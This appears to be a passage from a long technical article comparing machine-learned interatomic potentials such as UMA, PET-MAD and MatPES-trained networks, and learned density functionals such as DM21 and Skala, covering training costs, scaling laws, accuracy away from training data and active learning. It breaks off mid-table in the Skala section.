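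Levine and colleagues wanted labels that would stay useful for a long time, so they chose the functional ωB97M-V, which is among the most accurate for general chemistry. They judged that only double hybrids are consistently more accurate, and that these would have taken too much computing. They also had to use a finer numerical grid than usual, because with ordinary grids the forces didn't quite match the slope of the energy, and the mismatch was significant compared with the errors of the best potentials. As potentials improve, flaws in DFT that chemists used to ignore begin to limit them, and removing those flaws means each label takes more computing.

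Dividing the total by the number of training structures gives about 47 core-hours per label. The work ran almost entirely on Meta's own servers when they would otherwise have been idle, so it probably cost much less than the market price of that much computing.

### One model for five kinds of DFT

The original UMA models were trained on 459 million structures. The training data included only a preview of OMol25 because that dataset was still growing. Later versions use the full dataset.

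| Dataset | Contents | Training structures | Average atoms | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | Inorganic crystals | 100.8 million | 19 | PBE |
| OMol25 preview | Molecules | 75.9 million | 52 | ωB97M-V |
| OC20++ | Molecules on catalyst surfaces | 229.1 million | 77 | RPBE |
| OMC25 | Molecular crystals | 24.9 million | 130 | PBE with a dispersion correction |
| ODAC25 | Porous frameworks for capturing CO₂ | 28.5 million | 178 | PBE with a dispersion correction |

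Different functionals give different energies for the same atoms. UMA therefore takes one more input, which tells it which dataset's DFT settings to imitate.

A network needs many parameters to fit this much data, but each extra parameter normally slows down every later use. Wood and colleagues get around the problem with a mixture of linear experts. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by one table of numbers, W. UMA-S stores 32 such tables, called experts, and blends them:

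y = W*x, where W* = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α₃₂W₃₂

The weights α depend only on the elements present, the charge, the number of unpaired electrons and the DFT settings, which normally stay fixed during a simulation. The program can therefore compute the blend W* once at the start and then run as fast as a network with a single table. UMA-S stores 150 million parameters but uses only 6 million at each step, and UMA-M stores 1.4 billion and uses 50 million. Blending also keeps the energy surface smooth, because the energy would jump if the network switched between experts as atoms moved.

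Training UMA-M used 128 graphics processors for two weeks and then 256 for another two, or about 129,000 GPU-hours. This equals about 9 million core-hours at the exchange rate that Foster and colleagues used for Orbformer. The newer chips draw more power than that rate accounts for, but even double that figure is less than 0.3% of the computing used to produce the OMol25 labels alone, so T is tiny next to Nc in the break-even formula from the first section.

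### Speed and accuracy

Meta released an updated small model, UMA-S-1.2, in March 2026. It has 64 experts and 290 million parameters, of which it still uses 6 million at a time. Its training data now also include polymers, solid–liquid interfaces and isolated pairs of atoms. On one H100 graphics processor, it completes 53 simulation steps per second for 100 atoms, 24 for 1,000 atoms and 1.3 for 10,000. The first UMA-S completed 16 steps per second for 1,000 atoms, but much of the improvement comes from better software that also speeds up older versions.

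At one femtosecond per step, 24 steps per second gives about 2 nanoseconds of simulated time per day. With 10,000 atoms, a modest size for a protein in water, the 100 nanoseconds of Chan's drug-binding example would take UMA-S-1.2 nearly two and a half years on one processor. UMA can divide a simulation among several processors, but it is still far from completing this one in a day.

Wood and colleagues list approximate targets for practical use beside UMA's average errors. The table gives both in meV. The targets for molecules are set at chemical accuracy, which is 43 meV.

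| Energy tested | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, per atom | 17.4 | 18.2 | 10–20 |
| Disordered metal alloys, per atom | 17.2 | 21.9 | 10–20 |
| Adsorption on unfamiliar catalysts | 64.5 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Molecules with unfamiliar formulas, total | 44.2 | 59.9 | 43 |
| Protein fragments containing metals, total | 78.9 | 55.0 | 43 |
| Molecular crystals, per atom | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
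| Adsorption in unfamiliar porous frameworks | 302.5 | 294.1 | 100 |

UMA's errors are at or close to their targets for crystals, catalysts and most molecules, but three times the target for porous frameworks. These errors are relative to DFT, not experiment.

An average over whole molecules also hides large differences between tasks. In tests by Levine and colleagues, UMA-S-1.2 ranked the shapes of flexible molecules with an average energy error of only 0.09 kcal/mol. The error was 4.1 kcal/mol for the energy of adding or removing an electron, and 5.7 kcal/mol for the gap between states with different numbers of unpaired electrons. These gaps often determine how a metal complex reacts, but larger networks improved them less than most other quantities, and Levine and colleagues expect that scale alone won't be enough. For molecules separated by more than 6 Å, the error fell from 4.5 kcal/mol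 in UMA-S-1.1 to 0.7 kcal/mol in UMA-S-1.2.

### The ledger

At one femtosecond per step, 140.6 million simulation steps cover about 141 nanoseconds. If each step would have taken as much DFT computing as an average label, then 141 nanoseconds of simulation across all users replaces as much DFT computing as the OMol25 labels required. UMA-S-1.2 can run that many steps for 100 atoms in a month on a single graphics processor. At the conversion rate used earlier, that month equals about 50,000 core-hours, compared with 6.6 billion for the labels.

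Because of DFT's cubic scaling, the answer changes quickly with the size of the system.

| Atoms, relative to a system with average label cost | DFT time per step | Steps to break even | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 1/8 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 microseconds |
| The same | 1 | 141 million | 141 nanoseconds |
| Twice as many | 8 times | 18 million | 18 nanoseconds |
| Ten times as many | 1,000 times | 141,000 | 141 picoseconds |

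The largest molecules account for most of the computing, so a system whose label took the average amount of computing has noticeably more than 50 atoms. If it has 100, the last row describes a system of 1,000 atoms, and UMA-S-1.2 runs those 141,000 steps in an hour and forty minutes. A surrogate does best at this size, provided that it stays accurate for systems much larger than the ones it was trained on.

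UMA's savings look smaller when compared with what chemists would have done without it. Hardly anyone would run a long simulation with ωB97M-V and a fine grid. They would choose a faster functional, and if that took a tenth of the time, the break-even point would move to 1.4 microseconds. Most of them wouldn't have run the simulation at all, so the estimated savings include core-hours that nobody would have used. The estimate is better evidence that new calculations have become possible than that chemistry now uses less computing.

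Retraining can take little computation or a great deal, depending on what changes. A better network can reuse the old labels, and at least four designs have already been trained on OMol25, so each retraining adds only T. The labels become partly obsolete, however, when a better functional is available. Levine and colleagues recomputed several well-known datasets because their labels came from inconsistent or less accurate methods. If chemists come to prefer another functional to ωB97M-V and want a full replacement for OMol25, they will have to compute the labels again.

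Building a new dataset makes no sense for a one-off question. A chemist who needs a thousand energies of typical OMol25 molecules can compute them directly in about 47,000 core-hours. Now that UMA exists, the same chemist can get them with very little computation, because Meta has already generated the training data and trained the model. But if the chemist's molecules are unlike anything in the training set, someone has to compute new labels, and direct DFT is again the sensible choice. Someone who recomputes one step in every hundred with DFT, to check that the potential is still reliable, also can't reduce the computation by more than a factor of 100, however fast the potential is.

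### What additional labels buy

Before training the large models, Wood and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number of parameters and the amount of data. They fixed a budget of arithmetic operations and divided it in different ways, giving small networks many examples and large networks few. For each budget, one network size gave the lowest error. Repeating this for budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations gave power laws for ordinary networks without experts:

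best number of parameters ∝ C^0.61

best number of atoms to train on ∝ C^0.39

error ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.29

Here C is the number of operations, and the error is the weighted mix of energy and force errors that training minimises. The three laws imply that halving the error takes about 11 times as many parameters, 50 times as many operations and 4.6 times as many atoms. Computing 4.6 times as many labels as OMol25 contains, with the same computation per label, would take 30 billion core-hours.

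For the planned budget of about 10²² operations, the laws gave a size of roughly 700 million parameters, which was used for the large model, UMA-L. That is a hundredfold extrapolation from the largest budget tested, and some results suggest that the trend was already weakening. The advantage of mixing experts shrank as the networks grew, and Wood and colleagues suspect that the amount of data had become the limiting factor. Training on the same data more than two or three times also led to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples better but new ones worse.

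OMol25 allows a more direct test of how much additional labels help, because Levine and colleagues also trained the same networks on a subset of 4 million structures. For one medium-sized network, training on the full set, with 35 times as many labels, reduced the average energy error on unfamiliar formulas by about a third, from 2.05 to 1.35 kcal/mol. At that rate, halving the error would take about 370 times as many labels. This estimate is pessimistic because a network of fixed size can't take full advantage of more data, but the contrast with 4.6 shows how uncertain any forecast of the number of labels needed is.

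The subset would have taken roughly 190 million core-hours at the average computing time per calculation. How many labels a potential needs depends heavily on what chemists use it for. For ranking molecular shapes, training on the subset brought the network's error down to 0.12 kcal/mol, and the full set improved this only to 0.08. For adding or removing electrons, the full set reduced the error from 5.5 to 3.4 kcal/mol.

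Counting labels can also be misleading. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) notes that "data" has no settled meaning in this field, and limits its analysis to the number of unique training structures. Even unique structures may contain little new information, because many datasets include successive steps of the same relaxation, in which the atoms hardly move. Most of the atomic neighbourhoods that a potential learns from are nearly identical too.

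### Smaller, better chosen training sets

In *PET-MAD, a universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling*, Mazitov, Bigi and colleagues (2025) set out to train their model on fewer than 100,000 structures. They started with known crystals and made the set more varied by displacing atoms, replacing elements at random, cutting out surfaces and tiny clusters, and adding organic molecules. They labelled all 95,595 structures with the same DFT settings so that the network would train on consistent energies.

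The comparison models were trained on between 1.6 and 32 million structures, mostly inorganic crystals. On drug-like molecules, PET-MAD's energy error was 3.7 meV per atom, while the others' errors ranged from 10.6 to 70.8. On one large collection of inorganic crystals, its error was 22 meV per atom, compared with 5.5 for the best competitor, Orb-v2, which had the advantage of being trained on that collection. PET-MAD's small, varied training set gave it much broader coverage, but some loss of accuracy on the materials that the larger sets covered most densely. Mazitov told Nosengo (2025), in *New model makes machine learning potentials more accurate and more accessible*, that choosing data carefully can make training affordable for laboratories with small budgets.

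Nequix is often mentioned alongside PET-MAD, but it mainly saves on training. In *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget*, Koker, Kotak and Smidt trained the 700,000-parameter network in 100 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of what most comparable models take. It ranked third on two benchmarks among models trained on MPtrj, a set of about 1.5 million DFT calculations. Nequix therefore shows that T can be much smaller. It used the same labels as its rivals, so it provides little evidence about whether those labels were necessary. Its accuracy on molecules and surfaces is unknown.

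For crystals, *Atoms that Matter* (2026) concludes that the largest datasets are 99% redundant, and that local chemistry can guide the choice of the remaining 1%. The main example is OMat24, which has more than 100 million structures. It starts from crystals in existing databases and adds many altered versions of each, which share most of their atomic neighbourhoods. Anyone who can recognise the redundant structures from geometry alone can leave them out before running any DFT. The 99% figure may not apply to OMol25. One per cent of that set would be 1.4 million labels, or about 66 million core-hours, but even models trained on the 4-million subset were considerably less accurate on charged and metal-containing systems. That subset was a broad sample, though, and one chosen to avoid repetition might do better.

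The best results from small datasets come from networks first trained on large ones. Bigi and colleagues trained a network on OMat24, then fine-tuned it on PET-MAD's dataset, which is more than a thousand times smaller. The errors were about half those of a network trained on the PET-MAD dataset alone. Malosso, Bigi and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning*, took the same approach with an enlarged set of 362,646 structures and 102 elements, labelled with a more accurate functional called r²SCAN. Their medium-sized network reached an average force error of 30 meV/Å, against 65 for the original PET-MAD on its own test set. Fine-tuning took about 350 GPU-hours. Mixing in some of their earlier, less accurate labels during fine-tuning made the r²SCAN forces about 25% more accurate.

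These results suggest that most of the computing spent on labels is avoidable for a potential that only has to be roughly right, and that much of the rest can go on labels that each take little computing. The network learns the general form of chemistry, including how energies behave under rotation, from a large set of modest quality, and a few hundred thousand better labels then correct the details. At 47 core-hours each, 362,646 labels would take 17 million core-hours, which many national computing centres could provide. But choosing structures well reduces only the number of labels, N, and not the computing needed for each one. At the 2.8 million core-hours that the FeMo-co benchmark took, the same number of labels would still require about 150 times as much computing as all of OMol25.

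### Errors in the labels

A machine-learned potential is trained to match its labels, whether or not they are right. If a functional puts a reaction barrier 3 kcal/mol too low, a perfect surrogate of it will too. More labels from that functional, or a larger network, will only bring the prediction closer to the wrong value.

UMA users choose which density functional the model approximates, and therefore which functional's errors it inherits. The OMol25 setting approximates ωB97M-V and the catalyst setting approximates RPBE, so UMA can predict different forces and reaction energies for the same atoms. Its training does not establish which predictions are more accurate.

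The choice of functional can matter more than the quality of the network. Bigi and colleagues tested how well two versions of PET predict how strongly crystals resist shearing. The version fine-tuned on PET-MAD's dataset had an error of 15.6 gigapascals, against 8.7 for the other. They attribute the difference to the benchmark's DFT settings, which differ from those used for that dataset. When they tested the potentials against labels computed with the same settings as their training data, the same version was the most accurate on most of the datasets.

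PET-MAD also gives an uncertainty for each energy, which is larger for structures unlike those in the training set. This helps identify gaps in the data, but the uncertainty is calculated without any reference outside DFT, so it can be very small even when the functional's energy is badly wrong.

A trained network can help identify one type of bad label. DFT programs sometimes settle on the wrong electronic state and give an energy that doesn't fit with those of similar structures. Malosso and colleagues trained a preliminary potential and discarded structures whose DFT energy differed from its prediction by more than three times the expected error, which removed about 21,000 of 384,000 structures. This method works because such mistakes are irregular. Every calculation in the dataset also leaves out spin polarisation, the imbalance between spin-up and spin-down electrons that makes iron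 magnetic, and Malosso and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is important. The filter can't detect this omission because all the labels share it and so remain consistent with one another.

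## Universal potentials outside their training data

The break-even estimates for a universal potential hold only where the potential is accurate, but it returns an energy and forces even for arrangements of atoms unlike any in its training set.

Much of the evidence concerns potentials built on the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations on crystals. To find a crystal's stable structure, a DFT program starts from a guess and moves the atoms to lower the energy until the forces on them nearly vanish, a process called relaxation. The MPtrj dataset collects snapshots from these relaxations. *Evaluating and improving the predictive accuracy of mixing enthalpies and volumes* (2024) reports 1,580,395 snapshots and about 49 million atomic forces. The snapshots cover 145,923 compounds, about eleven for each. *CHGNet* (2023), which introduced a potential of the same name, reports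 that the dataset excludes any structure more than 1 eV per atom above the relaxed one. Most atoms in MPtrj are therefore close to their resting positions, where forces are small.

CHGNet and another widely used potential, MACE-MP-0, were trained on MPtrj. M3GNet was trained on an earlier, smaller selection of about 188,000 structures from the same database.

### Energy surfaces that are too flat

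Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested M3GNet (version 2021.2.8), CHGNet (version 0.3.0) and MACE-MP-0 (the December 2023 release) away from equilibrium. They took 1,000 crystals that weren't in any of the training sets and simulated each at 1,000 K for 20 picoseconds. They then picked ten snapshots of each crystal, computed the forces with DFT and with each potential, and fitted a straight line:

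F(potential) ≈ s × F(DFT)

If a potential made only random errors, s would be 1. For all three potentials, s was below 1 in more than 90% of the crystals. Deng and colleagues call this softening, because the energy surface is too flat, as if the springs between the atoms were too weak. For the lithium compound Li₂B₃PO₈, CHGNet's s was 0.86. A spring's frequency is proportional to the square root of its stiffness, so if all the springs were weaker by that factor, the atoms would vibrate about 7% too slowly.

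The same bias appeared in most of the 147 surface energies and roughly 130 defect energies that the team computed. It matters most for the barriers that ions cross as they move through a crystal. Along 470 paths for magnesium ions, the average error in the barrier was 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet, and most of the predicted barriers were too low. At room temperature, underestimating a barrier by 0.30 eV makes the predicted hopping rate more than 100,000 times too high. A chemist screening battery materials with these models would mistake poor conductors for good ones.

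Deng and colleagues blame the softening on the training data, which contain mostly small forces. Network size probably matters too, since MACE-MP-0 has 11 times as many parameters as CHGNet and softened less on the same data.

Because the error is so regular, a little data removes much of it. Multiplying every predicted energy by a constant c also multiplies every force by c, so in principle a single DFT force is enough to determine c. Deng and colleagues fitted c for CHGNet to one snapshot of Li₂B₃PO₈, which raised s from 0.86 to 0.97 and lowered the average force error from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Retraining the whole network on ten snapshots lowered the error to 0.125 eV/Å.

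One snapshot corrected most of the softening but left seven-eighths of the force error. Across the 1,000 crystals, the best possible value of c would have reduced the error by about 15%. The test snapshots came from the same compound as the training snapshot, so each new compound might need its own correction. According to the preprint's abstract, a single additional data point can effectively rectify softening. The abstract of the published version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, omits the single data point but still describes a considerable fraction of the errors as highly systematic and efficiently correctable.

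### Sampling away from equilibrium

If near-equilibrium data cause softening, the same network should soften less when trained on structures farther from equilibrium. Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials* with a new dataset called MatPES. They also wanted to fix two other faults in the relaxation data. Only some of the old calculations include a correction for electrons that stay close to one atom, and this inconsistency can put artificial steps in the energy surface. The DFT settings had also changed over more than a decade.

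They started with 281,572 crystal structures, including enlarged cells, and simulated each at 300 K with a version of M3GNet. This gave 281 million snapshots without any DFT. A program grouped the snapshots by overall structure and then by atomic neighbourhood, and kept the smallest structure from each group to save DFT time. This left fewer than one snapshot in 500. The team added relaxed crystals and ran new DFT calculations on all 504,811 structures. Calculations with the standard functional PBE succeeded for 434,712 of them.

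Networks of the same design softened much less when trained on MatPES, though a small bias remained. The clearest practical difference appeared in simulations of 172 battery materials heated from 300 K to 2,100 K, run with a small network called TensorNet. Some simulations broke down as atoms flew off or the crystal blew up. By 1,500 K, this had happened in about 65% of simulations with the version trained on the old relaxation data, but in under 10% with the version trained on MatPES. A third version, trained on the 100 million structures of OMat24, failed in about 55% of cases, although it predicted how well ions move as accurately as the MatPES version. TensorNet has only 838,000 parameters, so a larger network might have benefited more from OMat24.

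Kaplan and colleagues also report that networks trained on MatPES had energy errors 5 to 20 times lower than networks trained on the other datasets, but these figures deserve less weight because the test structures came from MatPES. So far MatPES covers only crystals at room temperature, and extending it to surfaces, defects and transition states would require more labels.

### Elements, and a crystal pulled into a wire

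Universal potentials can be inaccurate even for pure elements. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) tested five potentials, none of them trained on MPtrj: MACE-MATPES-PBE-0, MACE-OMAT-0, MatterSim-v1.0.0-5M, PET-MAD 1.0.2 and their own MACE-Unary, trained on about 24,000 structures of pure elements. To test accuracy near equilibrium, they stretched and compressed simple crystals and compared the equilibrium volume each potential predicted with the DFT value. MACE-OMAT and MatterSim were the most accurate for transition metals, but they were less accurate than MACE-Unary for alkali metals such as sodium, despite their far larger training sets.

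To test the potentials far from equilibrium, the team used minima hopping, which searches for stable structures by alternating short high-temperature simulations with relaxation. They ran it for 15 elements from random starting points and checked whether each potential found the structures listed in the Materials Project. For silicon, all five found both the stable diamond structure and a hexagonal one only 14 meV per atom higher in energy. For tellurium, none found the known structures, although the relaxations ran smoothly. For magnesium, many relaxations failed, yet the MACE models and MatterSim found every known structure. PET-MAD had the smoothest energy surface and the fewest failed relaxations, but generally found the fewest known structures.

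All five potentials often ranked the structures they found incorrectly by energy. Ranking them is a harsh test because the true energies often differ by only a few meV per atom. The scoring also gives zero to any potential that finds fewer than two known structures, so a low score can result from a poor search rather than an incorrect ranking.

Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026), in *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, tested 26 pretrained potentials on one material, zirconia (ZrO₂), in different shapes. Electron microscopy had shown two joined zirconia grains pulling apart, with the neck between them thinning to a wire of single atoms. The team computed DFT labels for bulk crystal, surfaces, particles, necks and wires, and compared the potentials' predictions with them. The average force error was around 400 meV/Å. The best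 potential, ORB-V3, reached 197 meV/Å, with its largest errors in necks and wires. The test excluded structures with any force above 3 eV/Å, so errors might have been larger for the most strained arrangements.

Fine-tuning two potentials, MACE-MP Large and the Direct-20 OMAT version of ORB-V3, helped but made some predictions worse. Training on wires alone raised the energy errors for several other shapes, which the team calls negative transfer. Training on a mixture of all five shapes made the errors more even, but it increased the errors for vibrations of the bulk crystal, from 0.79 to 1.65 THz for MACE and from 0.54 to 3.07 THz for ORB. The original potentials were the most accurate for these vibrations, presumably because their training sets contain many bulk crystals.

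### New molecules from familiar parts

A chemist who knows alcohols and aldehydes can guess much about carboxylic acids, whose acid group combines the oxygen groups of both. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) built the GMD benchmark to test whether potentials can generalise in a similar way. They trained eight network designs from scratch and fine-tuned UMA-Small and three sizes of MACE-MP-0, using 1,000 DFT-labelled snapshots of each training molecule. The last column compares force errors on the test molecules with errors on new snapshots of the training molecules.

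| Task | Training molecules | Test molecules | Force errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain extension | Alkanes with 2–6 carbons | Alkanes with 7–13 carbons | Many models stay accurate |
| Fusion | Mainly alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids | Over 10 times higher for MACE trained from scratch |
| Duplication | One acid group | Two acid groups | Almost 10 times higher for the same model |
| Combination | Two acid groups or two amine groups | One of each | Smaller gap; none for UMA-Small |
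| Fission | Carboxylic acids | Alcohols and aldehydes | About 10 times higher for most models |

On the fusion task, most of the error was in the acid group, while predictions for the carbon chain were accurate. The predicted forces mostly had the right direction but the wrong magnitude. Pretraining didn't consistently help, and on chain extension a MACE network trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned universal potentials.

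Energy errors grew even more than force errors, by about a thousand times for MACE on the duplication task. Part of this increase may arise because every training molecule in that task has the formula CₙH₂ₙO₂. Hydrogen always increases in step with carbon, so the total energies don't determine how much each element contributes. A molecule with two acid groups has two fewer hydrogens for the same number of carbons. An error in hydrogen's contribution then shifts the total energy by a constant, which has no effect on the forces.

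The benchmark also assumes that the training molecules contain enough information to predict the test molecules. That is debatable for fusion and fission, because the two oxygens in an acid group share electrons, and the group's O–H bond behaves differently from an alcohol's. Nourollah and colleagues concede that some of the fission task's difficulty comes from new local chemistry.

Without fine-tuning, the medium MACE-MP-0 had similar errors on a training molecule and a test molecule from the fusion task. Fine-tuning greatly reduced its error on the training molecule but hardly changed its error on the test molecule. Nourollah and colleagues suggest that both molecules lie well within the range of typical pretraining data, but that fits MACE-MP-0 poorly, since its training set, MPtrj, consists of solid crystals. The errors before fine-tuning could be similar because both molecules are about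 equally far from the training set.

### Building in a rule about bonds

A designer can also restrict the formula so that it behaves sensibly where there are no data. Kohata (2026), in *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential*, does this with a potential called BOBOP. The energy of the bond between two atoms a distance r apart is

V = f(r) × [V_R(r) − b V_A(r)]

V_R is a repulsion, V_A is an attraction, and f switches both off at a cutoff distance. The bond order b is 1 for an isolated pair and falls towards 0 as the number of neighbours grows, because an atom has a limited number of electrons to share among its bonds. An early version of the rule set b = Z^(−δ), where Z is the number of neighbours. If δ is ½, going from 4 neighbours to 12 weakens each bond by 42%.

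Kohata trained BOBOP on 17,293 carbon structures and compared it with ACE, a more flexible potential fitted to the same data. Both described liquid carbon well at 50 gigapascals. At 500 and 1,000 gigapascals, which the training set covers poorly, the ACE simulations collapsed to an impossibly small volume. The BOBOP simulations stayed stable, and their atomic arrangements agreed well with DFT.

BOBOP's built-in rule can't fully make up for missing training data. After training only on graphene and diamond, BOBOP gave inaccurate energy minima for two other carbon structures. A flexible network can also be more accurate outside its training range. In Kohata's test on a small organic molecule, BOBOP was trained on data at 300 K and had an energy error of 70 meV at 1,200 K, compared with 30 meV for a MACE network trained on the same data. BOBOP also needs a separate fit for each dataset, so it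 isn't yet a universal potential.

### Active learning

When no rule covers the gap, the usual remedy is active learning, which adds labels where the potential seems to need them:

1. Run a simulation with the current potential.
2. Estimate the uncertainty of each snapshot and select those above a threshold.
3. Run DFT on the selected snapshots.
4. Add the new labels to the training set and retrain the potential.
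5. Repeat with the retrained potential until few snapshots exceed the threshold.

The loop matters because an inaccurate potential also produces unrepresentative snapshots. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, tested this with MACE-MP-0b on a liquid of choline chloride and citric acid containing cobalt and lithium ions. Neither component of the solvent is in MPtrj. In one approach, they ran five simulations with the original potential, labelled 50 snapshots and fine-tuned once. In the other, they labelled about ten snapshots, fine-tuned, continued the simulation with the improved potential, and repeated this for five rounds. They took snapshots at regular intervals instead of selecting them by uncertainty, but the loop was otherwise the same.

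On 22 separate test structures, the original potential's energy error was 21.2 meV per atom. Fine-tuning it once on 50 snapshots reduced the error to 10.2. Fine-tuning in rounds reduced it to 6.0 after two rounds, with about 21 labels, and to 5.8 after five. The O–H bond lengths varied too much in the original potential's snapshots, so the snapshots didn't resemble the liquid that a more accurate potential would produce.

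This fine-tuning took fifty labels on cells of about 200 atoms, while a long simulation runs for millions of steps, so by the break-even rule it saves computation almost at once. But the labels cover only one liquid, and broader coverage can require far more. Ten labels improved predictions for one lithium compound, while room-temperature crystals in general took more than 400,000.

### Warning signs and their blind spots

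Active learning depends on step 2, because a program can only select snapshots that it can identify as doubtful. Ordinary test errors aren't enough to identify them. Wong and Yang's two approaches gave nearly the same force errors, yet chlorine twice pulled a hydrogen atom off an oxygen in an 8-nanosecond simulation with the potential that had been fine-tuned once. This shouldn't happen in this liquid. No bonds broke with the other potential, though the team ran only one long simulation with each. A smooth run doesn't prove much either, as the tellurium case showed.

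One direct approach measures how far an atom's neighbourhood lies from the training set. Wong and Yang described each neighbourhood by a list of numbers, d, and found the main patterns of variation in the training set. They then rebuilt each new list from those patterns as closely as possible, giving d′, and computed

Q = |d − d′|²

A large Q means that the training set contains nothing similar. During the first false reaction, Q for the hydrogen atom rose to more than two standard deviations above its average. It fell again when the hydrogen bonded to another oxygen, because the new O–H bond resembled those in the training set, even though the product was wrong. Q can therefore detect unfamiliar atomic surroundings, but not an impossible reaction between familiar ones.

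Another common method trains several copies of a network from different random starts and treats disagreement between them as a warning. But the copies can all make the same mistake. Kohata's four copies of BOBOP, trained on graphene and diamond, agreed closely over a wide range of distances, even though the potential misplaced the minima of the two structures outside its training data. A strong built-in formula makes the copies agree whether or not the formula is right. Recomputing some snapshots with DFT, including some that raised no warning, is a more dependable check, but each snapshot requires another reference calculation.

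### Interpolation between neighbourhoods

These failures support the view that surrogates interpolate, provided that they interpolate between atomic neighbourhoods rather than whole molecules. A 13-carbon alkane is longer than any chain in a training set that stops at six carbons, but the set already contains the neighbourhoods of nearly all its atoms. A potential that adds up atomic contributions can therefore handle the longer chain without any new chemistry. The acid group is a new neighbourhood, and the errors jump there. Even BOBOP's success with compressed carbon was only partly extrapolation, because its training set had too few crowded, high-pressure arrangements but did include atoms as close together as 0.6 Å.

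But the universal potentials did better than a lookup of stored examples would have. The three softened potentials got the general shape of the energy right along the magnesium paths, and much of their error was in the scale. MACE-MP-0b, which was trained on crystals, simulated an organic liquid well enough for a few dozen labels to correct much of its energy error. This transfer greatly reduces the number of new labels that a new material needs, but some are still needed, because nobody could have known the size of the error for necks, wires and acid groups without running the reference calculations.

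## Skala: learning the density functional instead of the energy

A machine-learned potential has to learn everything about the electrons from examples, so an unfamiliar acid group or a thin wire of atoms can cause large errors. A learned density functional has less to learn from data, because a DFT program still solves for the electrons of each new molecule and computes most of the energy from known formulas. The network supplies only the exchange-correlation term, Eₓc. This approach gives up most of a potential's speed, since every use requires a full DFT calculation.

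### The Kohn-Sham loop

A DFT program can't find the density in one step, because the forces on each electron depend on where the other electrons are. It goes round a loop instead:

1. Guess the density, usually by adding up the densities of separate atoms.
2. Compute the potential that each electron feels. This is the pull of the nuclei, plus the repulsion of the whole electron density, plus a correction vₓc, which measures how much Eₓc changes if the density at one point rises slightly.
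3. Solve the equation for a single electron in that potential, and fill the lowest orbitals.
4. Add up the squares of the filled orbitals to get a new density.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new density, and stop when it no longer changes.

This loop uses a learned functional twice, taking the network's output, Eₓc, for the final energy and its derivative, vₓc, for step 2. An error in the derivative shifts the density, which becomes the network's input in the next round. If the derivative is too erratic, the loop may never converge. Machine-learned potentials don't have this problem, because their input is just the positions of the atoms.

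### DM21 and half an electron

The best-known early attempt was DM21, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021. They wanted to fix a fault that shows up even in the simplest molecule, H₂⁺, in which two protons share one electron. When the protons are far apart, each has half an electron. The total energy must still be that of one hydrogen atom, −0.5 hartree, so half an electron on one proton must have an energy of −0.25 hartree. More generally, the exact energy follows a straight line between whole numbers of electrons. Most functionals give a curve that falls below this line, so they spread electrons out too readily.

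A similar rule applies to spin. In a stretched H₂ molecule, each atom can hold half a spin-up electron and half a spin-down one, and the atom's energy must equal that of an ordinary hydrogen atom. Most functionals give an energy that is too high.

The DeepMind team added imaginary atoms with fractional charges and spins to the training set. Their labels took hardly any computing, because the two rules determine them from the energies of ordinary atoms. Sargsyan and Hsu point out that the team imposed the rules through the training loss, so DM21 is not guaranteed to follow them exactly. The approach worked well on stretched chains of hydrogen atoms, a standard example of strong correlation on which ordinary functionals fail.

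DM21 was trained on main-group chemistry (roughly, everything except the metals in the middle of the periodic table). In 2024 Heng Zhao, Tim Gould and Stefan Vuckovic reported that it doesn't extrapolate to transition-metal chemistry. Its energies were often about as good as those of B3LYP when a calculation finished, but the Kohn-Sham loop frequently failed to converge.

### What Skala computes

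Skala, from Microsoft Research, relies less on exact rules and more on data. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* describes version 1.1. A DFT program represents the density of a molecule on a grid of 10,000 to a million points, and Skala receives seven numbers at each point. Two are the densities of spin-up and spin-down electrons, three describe how steeply the densities change, and two give the kinetic energy of the electrons there. The functional has the form

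Eₓc = −0.93 Σ wᵢ (ρ↑ᵢ^(4/3) + ρ↓ᵢ^(4/3)) fᵢ

where wᵢ is the volume that grid point i stands for. If f were 1 everywhere, this would be the simplest approximation to the exchange energy, which treats each point as part of a uniform gas of electrons. The network's job is to choose f, between 0 and 2, at each point. The upper limit guarantees that Eₓc never falls below a bound that the exact functional is known to obey.

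At each point, the exact functional also depends on the density at other points. Conventional hybrid functionals include some of this information by calculating an exchange energy from the orbitals, which takes much more computation. Skala instead gathers a summary of the grid points around each atom at its nucleus, processes it and sends it back to the same points. It does this three times. This part of the network has about 54,000 of the 385,217 parameters, but it halves the average error on a smaller version of the main benchmark. The network's input describes only the electrons and doesn't identify the elements, so the same formula applies to carbon and silicon.

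Skala doesn't cover all of Eₓc. It uses a conventional add-on formula, with parameters developed for B3LYP, to calculate dispersion, the weak attraction between distant molecules.

Running the whole loop for every training example would take too much computing, and an untrained functional wouldn't converge anyway. The Skala team therefore trained the network for a million steps on fixed densities from B3LYP, paired with much more accurate energies. They then ran 20,000 further steps on densities from Skala's own loop. This second phase is simpler than it sounds. At the end of the loop the density minimises the energy, so a slight change in the density has no first-order effect on it. The program can therefore treat the density as fixed when it works out how to adjust the parameters:

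dE/dθ = ∂E/∂θ at the final density

Here θ stands for the network's parameters.

### 409,424 energy differences

Each label is one energy difference of CCSD(T) quality or better, extrapolated to an infinitely fine set of orbitals.

| Kind of energy difference | Training labels |
|---|---|
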